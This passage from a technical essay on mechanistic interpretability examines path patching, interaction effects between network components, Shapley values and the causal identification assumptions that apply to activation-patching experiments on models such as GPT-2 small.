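The last addition came from examining individual words on which the restricted network did worse than the original. One of the induction heads also seems to make tokens that have already appeared more likely to appear again. The standard explanation describes a real mechanism, but in this model it covers less than a third of the two heads' contribution, a gap whose size a list of important heads would not have shown.

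A claim can have a high proportion explained and still omit paths that contribute. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a network that decides by majority vote among identical components. Any set of paths that includes a majority of these components explains the output perfectly, even though the remaining components work in the same way.

Paths can also cancel each other. If layer A outputs −x and the residual stream carries x around it, switching either path alone changes the output, but switching both has no effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues count such a pair as unimportant, and they use the same alternative input for all the switched paths so that the pair still cancels. This seems reasonable, but it means that importance belongs to sets of paths, not to individual paths.

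The paths one has to list can depend on the direction of patching, as an imaginary circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. With denoising, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough, because the head then passes the right signal to the neuron without further patching. With noising, the experimenter also has to leave the connection from the head to the neuron intact.

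### From paths to edges

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path at a single position can go through any one of twelve heads or bypass them, then go through the MLP or bypass it. That makes 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths through twelve layers, without counting moves between positions or distinguishing queries, keys and values. Testing one set of paths takes little compute if intermediate results are reused, but reusing them doesn't help decide which sets to test. The number of ways to divide the total effect grows even faster. Under the formula of Daniel and colleagues, three mediators in sequence already have eight paths and 8! = 40,320 decompositions.

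The list of paths also depends on how the researcher draws the network. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that one can split an attention layer into heads, or one activation vector into several parts, without changing the function the network computes. Each split creates new paths. A path-specific effect therefore depends on the diagram chosen, which weakens the claim that effects belong to paths.

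In practice, researchers mostly work with edges, the individual connections between components. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each receiving head has three kinds of input, so there are 28,512 edges between heads if we ignore positions. This number is large but manageable. Geiger and colleagues define a circuit as a set of edges that preserves the behaviour when the experimenter cuts all the others. Conmy and colleagues (2023) automated the search for the edges to keep.

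The gradient method for estimating indirect effects works for edges too:

estimated edge effect = (rate of change of Y with the receiver's input) × (change in the sender's output).

Two backward passes are enough to estimate every edge effect on both inputs. In the two-mediator network, each of the four paths contains an edge that no other path uses. For these edges, the gradient on x0 gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the gradient on x1 gives 1, 2, 1 and 1. These values match the table of four paths exactly, but in a real network the gradients give only estimates, as they do for whole components.

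*The Same But Different* (2024) called path patching the most standard and widely accepted technique in mechanistic interpretability. In 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues counted path patching and the faster methods that followed it among the field's standard tools. They add that researchers no longer routinely search through combinations of heads, the method Wang and colleagues used to find the backup name movers, because it does not scale to larger models.

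Working with edges does not make the effects additive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Shi and colleagues (2024) cut connections in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Cutting all the model's connections did less damage than cutting only those in the circuit.

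## The view that interaction should be reported separately

If cutting every connection in a model does less damage than cutting only some of them, the effects of the parts can't simply add up. One response is to stop dividing the joint part of an effect among them. In the toy network, the bypass alone adds 2, the mediator alone adds 3, and the two together add a further 4. On this view, the 4 belongs to neither the mediator nor the bypass, and assigning it to either hides the fact that it requires both, so it is better to report all three numbers.

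### The argument from epidemiology

*A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) showed that what researchers often take for an indirect effect can contain both a pure indirect effect and an interaction. Ikram and VanderWeele argue that the interaction, which many analysts regard as a nuisance, carries medical information, and they use two diseases as examples. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but it heals if the reflux stops. The inflammation therefore causes harm only while the exposure continues, which makes the effect an interaction. A high dose of radiation damages the ovaries or testes and causes infertility. This damage remains after the exposure ends, so the effect is a pure indirect one. The total indirect effect could be the same in both cases, but stopping the exposure once the damage has appeared would help only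 the patient with reflux.

Another of their examples is the clownfish. All clownfish are born male, and in each group one adult male turns into a female. The group of males is the cause, the female is the mediator and the offspring are the outcome. Neither the males nor the female can produce offspring alone, so both pure effects are zero and the whole effect is interaction. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of the offspring is due to the female.

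Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the argument to transformers in their 2026 preprint. Noising measures the pure indirect effect plus the interaction, so three components would all score 7 and get the same rank if these two quantities were 7 and 0 for the first, 0 and 7 for the second, and 9 and −2 for the third. The first component has the same effect whichever prompt the rest of the network receives. The second has an effect only in combination with the rest of the changed input. The third has less effect when the bypass also carries the changed input, perhaps because other components do some of the same work.

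### Gates that one experiment misses

Heimersheim and Nanda use a small circuit to explain what each experiment can miss. Components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. C can be an AND gate, which switches on only if A and B are both on, or an OR gate, which switches on if at least one is on. A and B are on for the clean prompt and off for the corrupted one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds the ADDER gate, in which the inputs contribute separately.

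The AND gate has the same outputs as the earlier case in which both routes are needed, so its interaction is +1. The OR gate matches the case in which either route is enough, and its interaction is −1. An ADDER gate has no interaction.

In an AND gate C with inputs A and B, denoising A alone does nothing because B is still off. An experimenter who only denoises would find C but miss A and B, while noising finds all three. In an OR gate, noising A alone does nothing because B is still on, so only denoising finds all three. In an ADDER gate, either experiment finds all three. Heimersheim and Nanda compare AND gates to heads that depend on earlier heads, and OR gates to redundant backup heads.

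The gates also affect which circuit counts as correct. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, the smallest faithful circuit, one that preserves the behaviour on its own, contains every input of each AND and ADDER gate but only one input of each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit, one whose removal stops the network producing the behaviour, contains every input of each OR and ADDER gate but only one input of each AND gate. Two researchers could therefore publish different circuits for the same behaviour, each correct by its own criterion.

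Running both experiments on A identifies all three gates, but this doesn't work for every circuit. Suppose the output is 1 if P and Q are both on, or if R and S are both on. Denoising P doesn't change the output because Q is still off. Noising P doesn't change it because R and S still produce the output. The interaction of P with its bypass is then 0 − 0 = 0, so P looks useless in every test of a single component, even though P and Q together can produce the output.

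### Interaction as curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show what determines the size of an interaction. Let δM be the change in a component's output between the two prompts, and δB the change in everything that bypasses the component. Both are vectors that add to the same stream.

Now start from the stream in the baseline run, add a fraction s of δM and a fraction t of δB, and call the resulting output g(s, t). The four familiar runs are the four corners:

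- g(0, 0) = Y(x0, M(x0))
- g(1, 0) = Y(x0, M(x1))
- g(0, 1) = Y(x1, M(x0))
- g(1, 1) = Y(x1, M(x1))

The derivation takes three steps.

1. The pure indirect effect is the change in g as s goes from 0 to 1 while t stays at 0. The total indirect effect is the same change while t stays at 1.
2. Each of these changes is the slope of g in the s direction, summed along the way. The interaction, which is the difference between them, therefore sums the difference between the slopes at t = 1 and t = 0.
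3. The slopes differ only if the slope in s changes as t increases. The rate of that change is the mixed second derivative of g.

The interaction is therefore this second derivative, averaged over all values of s and t between 0 and 1. In terms of the stream,

interaction = δMᵀ H̄ δB,

where H̄ is the average of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream. In the toy network, the mixed second derivative of 2d + 3m + 4dm is 4 everywhere and both changes are 1, so the interaction is 4.

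The size of the interaction is therefore at most the length of δM times the length of δB times the largest curvature between the four runs. The interaction vanishes if the component doesn't change between the prompts, if the bypass doesn't change, or if the later layers add the effects of the two changes. It can also vanish when none of these is true, because positive and negative curvature may cancel in the average.

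A single neuron can produce either kind of gate. Suppose the component and the bypass each add 1 to the neuron's input. If its output stays at 0 until its input exceeds 1 and then rises one for one with the input, the four outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, as in an AND gate. If its output rises one for one from an input of 0 but levels off at 1, the four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1, as in an OR gate. When both changes move the input in the same direction, an upward bend in the neuron's output gives a positive interaction and a downward bend gives a negative one. When they move it in opposite directions, the signs reverse.

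The choice of prompts matters because it determines δM and δB. Vig and colleagues found little interaction among attention heads on Winobias. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, which differ only in "she" and "he" and so barely change the heads or the bypass. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activations of six IOI heads from the clean value to the other prompt's value, the average interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. A small interaction on two similar prompts is therefore weak evidence that a component works independently of the others, since a larger change of input might reveal an interaction.

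### An interaction for every subset

Circuit studies patch many components together, which brings in further interactions. Let Y(C) be the output when the network runs on x1 and every component in the set C has its x0 activation, and let Y(∅) be the output of the unpatched run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

Y(∅) − Y(C) equals the sum of the effects of noising each component in C separately, plus the sum of the cross-component interactions, xINT, over every subset of two or more components in C.

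For two components, the extra term is

xINT(A, B) = Y({A}) + Y({B}) − Y({A, B}) − Y(∅).

The terms for larger subsets follow the same alternating pattern, so each includes only what the terms for smaller subsets leave out. Each component's noising effect also includes its interaction with its own bypass. The joint effect of a set of components is therefore the sum of their pure effects, their interactions with their own bypasses, and the cross-component interactions.

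In the network with P, Q, R and S, patching all four components lowers the output from 1 to 0. The decomposition divides this effect of 1 as follows.

| Subsets | Number | Value of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single components (noising effects) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs that work together: PQ and RS | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs from opposite sides: PR, PS, QR and QS | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| Groups of three | 4 | −1 | −4 |
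| All four | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | | 1 |

Patching P and R together disables both sides, so the pairs reveal a loss that did not appear when components were tested singly. The groups of three and four are harder to interpret. They mainly correct for the same loss being counted four times, once in each of the four pairs.

A set of k components has 2ᵏ − k − 1 subsets with two or more members, so the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have more than 67 million interactions. The number of pairs is manageable, since all 144 heads of GPT-2 small form only 10,296. A researcher can reduce that number further by treating a group of similar heads as one component.

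### Why the signs are reversed

The cross-component interaction has the opposite sign to a component's interaction with its bypass, defined earlier. For an AND gate, the interaction with the bypass is +1 and the cross-component interaction is 0 + 0 − 0 − 1 = −1. For an OR gate, they are −1 and 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = +1.

This is because the two definitions start from different runs. A component's interaction with its bypass starts from the baseline and measures how much more the two routes add to the output together than the sum of what they add separately. The cross-component interaction starts from the clean run and measures how much more the output drops when two components are patched together than the sum of the drops from patching each alone. In an AND gate, patching A already reduces the output to zero, so patching B as well has no further effect. In an OR gate, patching A has no effect unless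 B is patched too. A positive cross-component interaction therefore suggests that one component backs up the other, while a negative one suggests that one depends on the other.

Interactions of both signs occur in GPT-2 small when it completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The output measure is the average logit of the year endings above 32 minus the average logit of the others. An earlier study had described the first four MLPs as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the MLPs' outputs with averages over prompts whose first year ends in 01, and measured the interaction of each pair of MLPs over 1,000 prompts.

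| Pair | Cross-component interaction |
|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | −0.286 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | −0.391 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | −0.361 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | −0.039 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | +0.216 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | +0.134 |

The negative values are consistent with the chain, and the positive ones show that MLP2's function overlaps with those of MLP1 and MLP3. Ablating MLP1 alone lowers the output by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 alone by 0.517, a total of 0.891, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107.

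The cross-component interaction can be negative without an AND gate, even in a linear network. Suppose A copies the input, B copies A, and the output copies B. Patching A, B or both destroys the whole effect, so the cross-component interaction is −1. It is negative only because patching B overwrites whatever B received from A. Noising and denoising A both give 1, so A has no interaction with its bypass. The two kinds of interaction can therefore differ not only in sign but also in whether they are zero.

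The reading also assumes that both components help. The cross-component interaction equals A's noising effect when B is patched minus A's noising effect when B is intact. If A works against the right answer, its noising effect is negative, and a positive interaction may mean that A does less harm once B is patched. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in the negative name movers of the IOI circuit.

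### Interaction depends on the scale

The earlier example with odds of 1, 2, 3 and 6 had an interaction in odds but none in log odds. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) reviews the arguments for additive scales, which compare differences, and multiplicative scales, which compare ratios. Course slides from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2017) give two examples with the risk of a disease under two exposures.

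| Risk with neither, first only, second only, both | Interaction in differences | Interaction in ratios (1 means none) |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, 4%, 10% | +3 percentage points | 1 |
| 2%, 5%, 7%, 10% | 0 | 0.57 |

The ratio is the risk with both exposures times the risk with neither, divided by the product of the risks with each exposure alone. Taking the logarithm turns this ratio into a difference, so effects that multiply a probability are additive on the log scale.

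The slides also state that if both exposures have an effect, there must be an interaction on some scale. If there were no interaction on either the additive or the multiplicative scale, the risk with both exposures and the risk with neither would have the same sum and the same product as the two risks with only one exposure. A sum and a product determine a pair of numbers, so the two pairs would be identical. The risk with neither exposure would then equal the risk with one of them alone, and that exposure would have no effect on its own.

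The same problem arises when a language model chooses between two names. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only options, and two components each add 2 to the logit difference in favor of "Mary".

| Logit difference without either component | Probability of "Mary" with neither, one, the other, both | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8%, 11.9%, 11.9%, 50.0% | +28 percentage points |
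| 0 | 50.0%, 88.1%, 88.1%, 98.2% | −28 percentage points |

Measured in logits, the two components don't interact in either case. Measured in probabilities, they resemble an AND gate when the logit starts at −4 and an OR gate when it starts at 0. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. They prefer the logit difference because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of the final stream.

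Changing the scale can't remove every interaction. In an exact AND gate, A has an effect only with B, and this is true on any scale that keeps the outputs in the same order. An interaction that reverses the direction of an effect also remains on any such scale. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study of *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection in younger people but prevent it in older ones. An interaction that remains on all of these scales is stronger evidence about a network's mechanism than one that appears only in probabilities.

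### What gradients leave out

Attribution patching, the gradient method for estimating indirect effects, treats the output as a linear function of the activations near a single run. This approximation leaves out the products of two changes that produce interactions. Its estimate for a set of components is therefore always the sum of the separate estimates, which assumes that the components don't interact with each other. A single gradient also can't show how much a component's effect depends on the bypass, because it measures the slope for only one state of the bypass.

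In the original toy network, taking a gradient on each prompt gives estimates of 3 and 7, and their difference of 4 is the interaction. This works only because the output is linear in m. With m² in place of m, the slope is 6m + 8dm, which is 0 on the baseline input and 14 on the changed one. The estimates now differ by 14, although the true effects are still 3 and 7 and the interaction is still 4. This difference includes the curvature along the mediator's own change as well as the curvature between the mediator and the bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoided such errors by running every patch exactly.

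### Is it a mistake to include the interaction?

Whether to include the interaction depends on the question. The total indirect effect has included it by definition since Robins and Greenland, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues make it sound like an error by describing it as inflating or deflating a noising score. If an engineer wants to know how far the toy network's output would fall if the mediator went back to its baseline value on x1, the correct answer is 7, which includes the interaction, and not 3, which leaves it out.

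The pure effect also depends on the bypass, since it measures what the mediator does while the bypass carries x0. Swapping the two prompts changes both pure effects but leaves the interaction at 4, so the interaction is the only one of the three reported numbers that doesn't depend on which prompt is the baseline. This seems a better reason to report it than the idea that it contaminates noising.

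Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow Ikram and VanderWeele in treating the interaction as useful information, and don't recommend removing it. A ranking by pure effects alone leaves out components that work only in combination with others. A large interaction is a sign that a component's effect depends on the prompt, and that ranking components one at a time may miss part of the mechanism.

### Dividing the interaction by a rule

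A researcher who needs one number per component can instead use a fixed rule to split the interaction among the components. The best-known rule comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed giving each member of a team their average contribution over every order in which the members could join. The earlier averages over orders, including the 4 for the bypass and the 5 for the mediator in the toy network, were Shapley values.

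In terms of the subset decomposition, the rule divides each cross-component interaction equally among the members of its subset:

Shapley value of A = noising effect of A + the sum of xINT(T) / (number of components in T) over every subset T of two or more components that contains A.

In the network with P, Q, R and S, component P gets 0 from noising, 2 × ½ from the pairs, −3 × ⅓ from the groups of three and ¼ from the group of four, for a total of ¼. Each of the other components also gets ¼, and the four values sum to the total effect. The rule gives credit to components that both noising and denoising would miss.

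Shapley values give each input of an AND gate ½, and they do the same for an OR gate, so they can't distinguish two components that need each other from two that can replace each other. An exact calculation for 144 heads would also have to cover 2¹⁴⁴ sets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers can sample random orders instead, but each order still takes up to 144 patched runs. In almost all of these runs, some heads have their activations from one prompt while the rest respond to the other, so the values average over many combinations that neither prompt produces. For a single component and its bypass, the Shapley values can be calculated by adding half of the interaction to each pure effect. The pure effects and interaction can't be recovered from the Shapley values, because shares of 4 and 5 could also come from two routes that don't interact.

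## Which identification problems vanish when every run can be computed

Natural effects depend on runs such as Y(x1, M(x0)), in which the mediator takes the value it would have under input x0 while the paths that bypass it receive x1. Epidemiologists have never observed this outcome in a patient, so much of their work on mediation is about identification, which means whether the data could determine a quantity. Adding patients makes an estimate more precise, but it cannot show which of two values of an effect is correct if both would produce exactly the same data.

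Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest concerns associations, the middle the results of interventions, and the highest counterfactuals, or what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. Answering a question requires information from that question's level or a higher one. Natural effects are counterfactual, so the information a randomised trial provides about interventions is not enough on its own to identify them.

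A researcher studying a neural network has its code and weights, which form a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) notes that such a model, once given, fixes the answers to observational, interventional and counterfactual questions.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) is more pessimistic. It accepts that patching supports claims about average effects over a set of prompts, but considers claims about the same prompt under an unobserved intervention largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. For a patch to a specified head, this seems wrong, because the researcher can run the unobserved intervention. The warning makes more sense for human concepts. To find out how a model would have answered if it had assumed the speaker was a doctor,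 a researcher first has to know which change in activations corresponds to that assumption, and rerunning the model doesn't identify it.

### Common causes

With patients, the usual assumptions begin with three pairs of variables that must have no hidden common cause.

The first problem is confounding between the input and the output. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, treated patients may do worse even though the drug works. Researchers deal with this by randomising the drug or adjusting for how ill the patients were. The problem vanishes in a network because the experimenter writes both prompts and runs the same model on each, so only the prompt differs.

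The input and the mediator can also share a cause. If the patients who get the drug are already prone to headaches, they would have taken more aspirin even without the drug. Again, choosing the prompts removes this problem for a neural network.

Randomising the drug doesn't remove confounding between the mediator and the output, because patients still choose their own aspirin. The patients in most pain may take the most aspirin and recover least, which makes aspirin look harmful. Networks have many such common causes. Suppose an early head A copies the input, a later head M copies A, and the output reads only A. M and the output are then perfectly correlated in recorded activations, but patching M doesn't change the output, because the output doesn't read it. An experimenter who sets M directly can therefore measure its effect on the output correctly, even though A is a common cause of both.

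Researchers analyzing a trial also assume that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which is false for vaccines. A language model keeps no memory between separate runs, so one prompt can't affect the output for another.

Another assumption, positivity, requires the data to contain the combinations that the researcher wants to compare. For example, some treated patients must take as little aspirin as untreated ones. Ordinary runs of a network violate this assumption. On x1 the mediator always has the value M(x1), so x1 never occurs with M(x0) unless the two values are equal. Someone who can only observe the network is therefore worse off than an epidemiologist, but patching M(x0) into a run on x1 creates the missing combination.

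Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, faced this problem because they estimated indirect effects without patching. They wanted to know which MLPs in two language models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, are responsible for toxic answers, but worried that a conversation's topic influences both the question and the toxicity of the answer. They recorded the models' activations and answers, sorted the questions into three topics, and weighted the runs to remove the association between question and topic. After this adjustment, responsibility for toxicity was spread over more MLPs, especially in Bloomz.

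Fotouhi and colleagues concede that positivity may fail because the question determines the activations. To make overlap more likely, they compressed both questions and activations to 25 numbers each. This compression also allows the topic to be a confounder. A topic can reach the model only through the words of the prompt, so once the exact words are fixed, there is nothing left to adjust for. But the 25 numbers may lose information about the words that the topic still carries.

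Topics still matter when choosing prompts. If the toxic questions are mostly about politics and the harmless ones about cooking, patching between them will also find components that respond to politics. This is a fault in the comparison, not a hidden cause that prevents the researcher from computing it.

### An assumption that no trial can test

Even with no hidden common causes, a trial can't determine Y(x1, M(x0)). In two imaginary towns, nobody recovers without the drug, and everyone who gets it takes aspirin if left to choose. Each town's patients fall into two groups of equal size that doctors can't tell apart.

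| Town and group | Takes aspirin if untreated | Recovers with the drug alone | Recovers with the drug and aspirin | Recovers with the drug and their untreated dose, Y(x1, M(x0)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, first half | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Town A, second half | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Town B, first half | No | No | Yes | No |
| Town B, second half | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A trial that randomised both the drug and aspirin would give the same results in the two towns. Half the patients recover with the drug alone, half recover with the drug and aspirin, and nobody recovers without the drug. In both towns, half of the patients not given the drug choose to take aspirin. Yet the pure direct effect of the drug is 100 percentage points in town A and zero in town B.

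Epidemiologists get an estimate from such data by assuming cross-world independence, which means that Y(x1, m), a patient's outcome under the drug at aspirin dose m, is independent of M(x0), the dose the same patient would take without the drug. Under this assumption, the estimated recovery rate is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½ in each town, which is wrong in both.

Robins and Greenland showed in 1992 that randomising both the exposure and the mediator doesn't separate direct from indirect effects when the exposure and mediator interact. Ryan Andrews and Vanessa Didelez (2021), in *Insights into the Cross-world Independence Assumption of Causal Mediation Analysis*, add that the cross-world independence assumption can fail even if the treatment affects no common cause of mediator and outcome. The two towns are an example. A doctor could observe each patient untreated and then give them the drug, but would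 have to assume that the patient had not changed in the meantime.

In a network, a pair of prompts takes the place of each group of patients, and noising gives Y(x1, M(x0)) for every pair. Because these values are computed, averaging them over many pairs requires no independence assumption.

The experimenter can test the assumption. For a single pair, M(x0) is one fixed value, so the assumption holds trivially. Over a data set, it implies that the average output on x1 stays the same when each prompt receives the baseline activation of a random pair instead of its own. In the towns, random doses would give a recovery rate of one half, while the patients' own doses give 1 in town A and 0 in town B. A similar difference in a network would show that the assumption is false, but the natural effects would still be correct.

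### The recanting witness

The remaining assumption about common causes is that the input doesn't affect any common cause of the mediator and the output. Pneumonia violates this assumption in Avin and colleagues' AZT example, because AZT can cause pneumonia, which leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics and also directly affects survival.

This makes pneumonia a recanting witness, meaning a variable that has to take one value along the path through antibiotics and another along the direct path. Avin and colleagues proved that experiments on a population can't determine the effect when such a variable is present.

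Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream creates this structure for every component of a transformer. In the IOI circuit, for example, S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a vector to the stream at the last position. Name mover 9.6 reads that vector, but the vector also reaches layers 10 and 11 without passing through 9.6. If the change of prompt alters the output of head 8.6, that head is a recanting witness for 9.6. Even a head in the first layer has a recanting witness, because the token vectors it reads also bypass it.

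Denoising nevertheless computes the effect through head 9.6 exactly. Let h(x) be the head's output on input x, and r(x) everything that bypasses it in its layer. The later layers receive only the sum of r and h, so we can write the final output as Φ(r, h), where Φ is all the computation that follows. The denoised run Y(x0, M(x1)) is then Φ(r(x0), h(x1)). Here h(x1) depends on head 8.6's x1 value and r(x0) contains its x0 value, so the denoised run uses both values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the change from the run on x0 to this run equals the path-specific effect as Avin and colleagues defined it, with the arrows that bypass the head held at baseline.

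For example, in the network with two mediators, M1 = x, M2 = x + M1 and Y = x + M1 × M2, so M1 is a recanting witness for M2. To noise M2, we insert its x0 value of 0, which was computed from M1 = 0. The output still uses M1 = 1, so it is 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. The effect is exactly 3 − 1 = 2, although M1 has to be 0 for computing M2 and 1 for computing Y.

Recanting witnesses and interactions are less closely connected than Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest when they treat the recanting witness as a reason to suspect that natural indirect effects contain interactions. If A copies the input, M copies A, and the output is A + M, then A is a recanting witness for M, but there is no interaction because noising and denoising M both give 1. Conversely, the toy network Y = 2d + 3m + 4dm has an interaction of 4 but no recanting witness, because the bypass and the mediator each copy the input separately.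 A recanting witness limits which effects can be identified from data, so computing every run solves that problem. It doesn't remove an interaction, which depends on how the later layers combine their inputs.

### Nicotine-free cigarettes

Some statisticians object that cross-world quantities don't describe anything a person could do. James Robins and Thomas Richardson answered with an example about smoking in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (2010). Smoking raises blood pressure, which can lead to a heart attack, and also harms the heart in other ways. Suppose nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of the smoke doesn't affect blood pressure. The four runs then correspond to four treatments a person could actually be given.

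| Product | Nicotine | Rest of the smoke | Corresponding run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | Y(x0, M(x0)) |
| Nicotine-free cigarettes | No | Yes | Y(x1, M(x0)) |
| Nicotine patch | Yes | No | Y(x0, M(x1)) |
| Ordinary cigarettes | Yes | Yes | Y(x1, M(x1)) |

A person who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes has the blood pressure of a non-smoker but is exposed to the rest of the smoke. A trial could therefore observe the outcome Y(x1, M(x0)). The researcher no longer has to assume cross-world independence, but does have to make assumptions about how nicotine and the rest of the smoke act. A trial can test some of these assumptions, for instance by measuring whether nicotine-free cigarettes raise blood pressure. Robins, Richardson and Ilya Shpitser developed the idea in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), and the resulting effects are also called separable effects.

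A network allows the same split literally, because an experimenter can feed x1 to the route through a head and x0 to everything else. Splitting the input isn't enough if there is a recanting witness, such as head 8.6. It feeds both head 9.6 and the route that bypasses head 9.6, and it sends the same signal to both whichever prompt it receives. The experimenter therefore also has to duplicate head 8.6, computing one copy from x1 for head 9.6 and another from x0 for the later layers. A patient's pneumonia can't be duplicated this way, but a copy of a head is exact and takes only computing time. The tree that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used for path patching makes all these copies explicitly.

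The comparison with cigarettes also has a limit. A smoker could switch to nicotine-free cigarettes, and a doctor would want to know the effect, but no user can write a prompt that sends one sentence to head 9.6 and another to the rest of GPT-2 small. Although the mixed run's output can be computed exactly, the run may put the later layers in a state that no prompt produces.

### Cross-world independence in a vision-language model

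Papers about networks still sometimes invoke cross-world independence. *CausalPrune* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to speed up vision-language models, which turn an image into hundreds or thousands of visual tokens. It discards most of these tokens and keeps those whose removal should change the output most. To justify scoring tokens layer by layer, it divides each token's effect into natural direct and indirect effects, with the model's hidden states as the mediators.

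In their appendix, they assume that, given the text of the question, Y(v, m) is independent of M(v′), even if v and v′ are different values of the visual token. From this they derive that the total effect is the sum of the natural direct and natural indirect effects. But they define both as pure effects, which add up to the total only if there is no interaction, and cross-world independence can't ensure there is none. In the toy network, every quantity is constant for a given pair of inputs, so independence holds automatically, yet the pure effects are 2 and 3 and the total is 9.

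Zheng and colleagues also use the assumption to derive formulas for the two effects in terms of conditional averages. They claim that one can compute these averages from ordinary forward passes, without intervening. One is the average output when the token is present but the mediator has the value it would have if the token were masked. For a given image and question, this combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so there are no outputs to average. One could look for the same hidden state in runs on other images, but then the other visual tokens would differ too. Patching would produce the missing output and make the assumption unnecessary.

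The paper argues that the assumption is satisfied partly because the question blocks every path created by a common cause. Its diagram doesn't support this, because the image is a common cause of all the visual tokens and the question isn't on the path from one visual token through the image to another. Masking a token directly would remove this problem without adjusting for the question.

None of this affects which tokens the method keeps, because the algorithm doesn't use the formulas. It multiplies gradients by token vectors, subtracts a correction based on the covariance between visual and text tokens, and mixes in a gradient score for each pruning layer. With 128 of 576 visual tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 63.2 over ten benchmarks, compared with 63.4 with all its tokens. Without the mediation step, the average was 63.0. The method doesn't rely on cross-world independence, so these results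 would be the same if that assumption were false.

### Choices that more runs cannot settle

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers making causal claims should state their identification assumptions, as papers in econometrics do. For activation patching, they list three:

- The chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- Patching doesn't activate dormant circuits that run in parallel.
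- The output measure reflects the property of interest.

None of the ten papers in one audit had a section devoted to such assumptions. A second audit, of 30 papers, had the same result, but its coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and a few publication details, so it is weak evidence about the full texts.

These three assumptions aren't needed to identify the effect of a patch, though stating them is good practice. Even if all three were false, running the patched model would still give Y(x0, M(x1)). They are needed to infer from that value how the network works. Lin and Liu are right that a good score on an evaluation doesn't justify this inference. Much of it depends on choices the researcher makes before running anything.

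Even when every run can be computed, a component's measured effect depends on the choice of baseline. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised each head of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Induction head 5.5 ranked second of 144 when the baseline prompt contained three unrelated names, but fell out of the top 26 when the baseline only swapped the names. Both rankings were computed exactly. They differ because the swapped prompt still has a repeated name for the head to detect, while the prompt with unrelated names does not. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) also treats the population of prompt pairs and patched components as part of the claim, since the reported patching score is an average over that population. The average may not describe any individual prompt.

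The researcher also has to choose the output scale. The same four runs can show an interaction in probabilities but none in logits, and computing more runs doesn't determine which scale to use.

The boundary of a component is another choice, and it determines what counts as the bypass. In GPT-2, each layer's MLP comes after the attention heads, so patching a head changes the MLP's output. In Pythia, another family of language models, the heads and MLP of a layer take the same input in parallel, so the MLP is part of the head's bypass and keeps its old value. A head is defined the same way in both models, but its indirect effect includes the response of the same layer's MLP only in GPT-2.

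A mediator's boundaries are harder to draw when it isn't a built-in part of the network. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe an activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. Lin and Liu report that Leask and colleagues (2025) found about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. The features available as mediators therefore depend on the size of the list. Directions in activation space have a related problem. Makelov and colleagues (2024) found that patching a direction can change the behaviour as expected even if the model doesn't normally depend on it.

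An edit to a prompt may change more than one thing. Changing "nurse" to "man" replaces a stereotype with an explicit gender, but it also removes the profession from the sentence. Drug trials use placebos to deal with the same problem, because taking a pill changes patients' expectations as well as their chemistry. The equivalent for a prompt is another comparison that changes the profession but not its associated gender. A researcher can run this comparison in seconds, but must first identify the difference that needs controlling.

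### Random draws in generated text

So far, the output has been a number that the prompt and the weights fully determine, such as a logit difference. A chatbot, however, usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Its answer then depends on the random draws as well as on the prompt and the mediator, so the draws are part of the unit. If the patched and unpatched answers are produced with different draws, the difference between them reflects chance as well as the effect of the patch.

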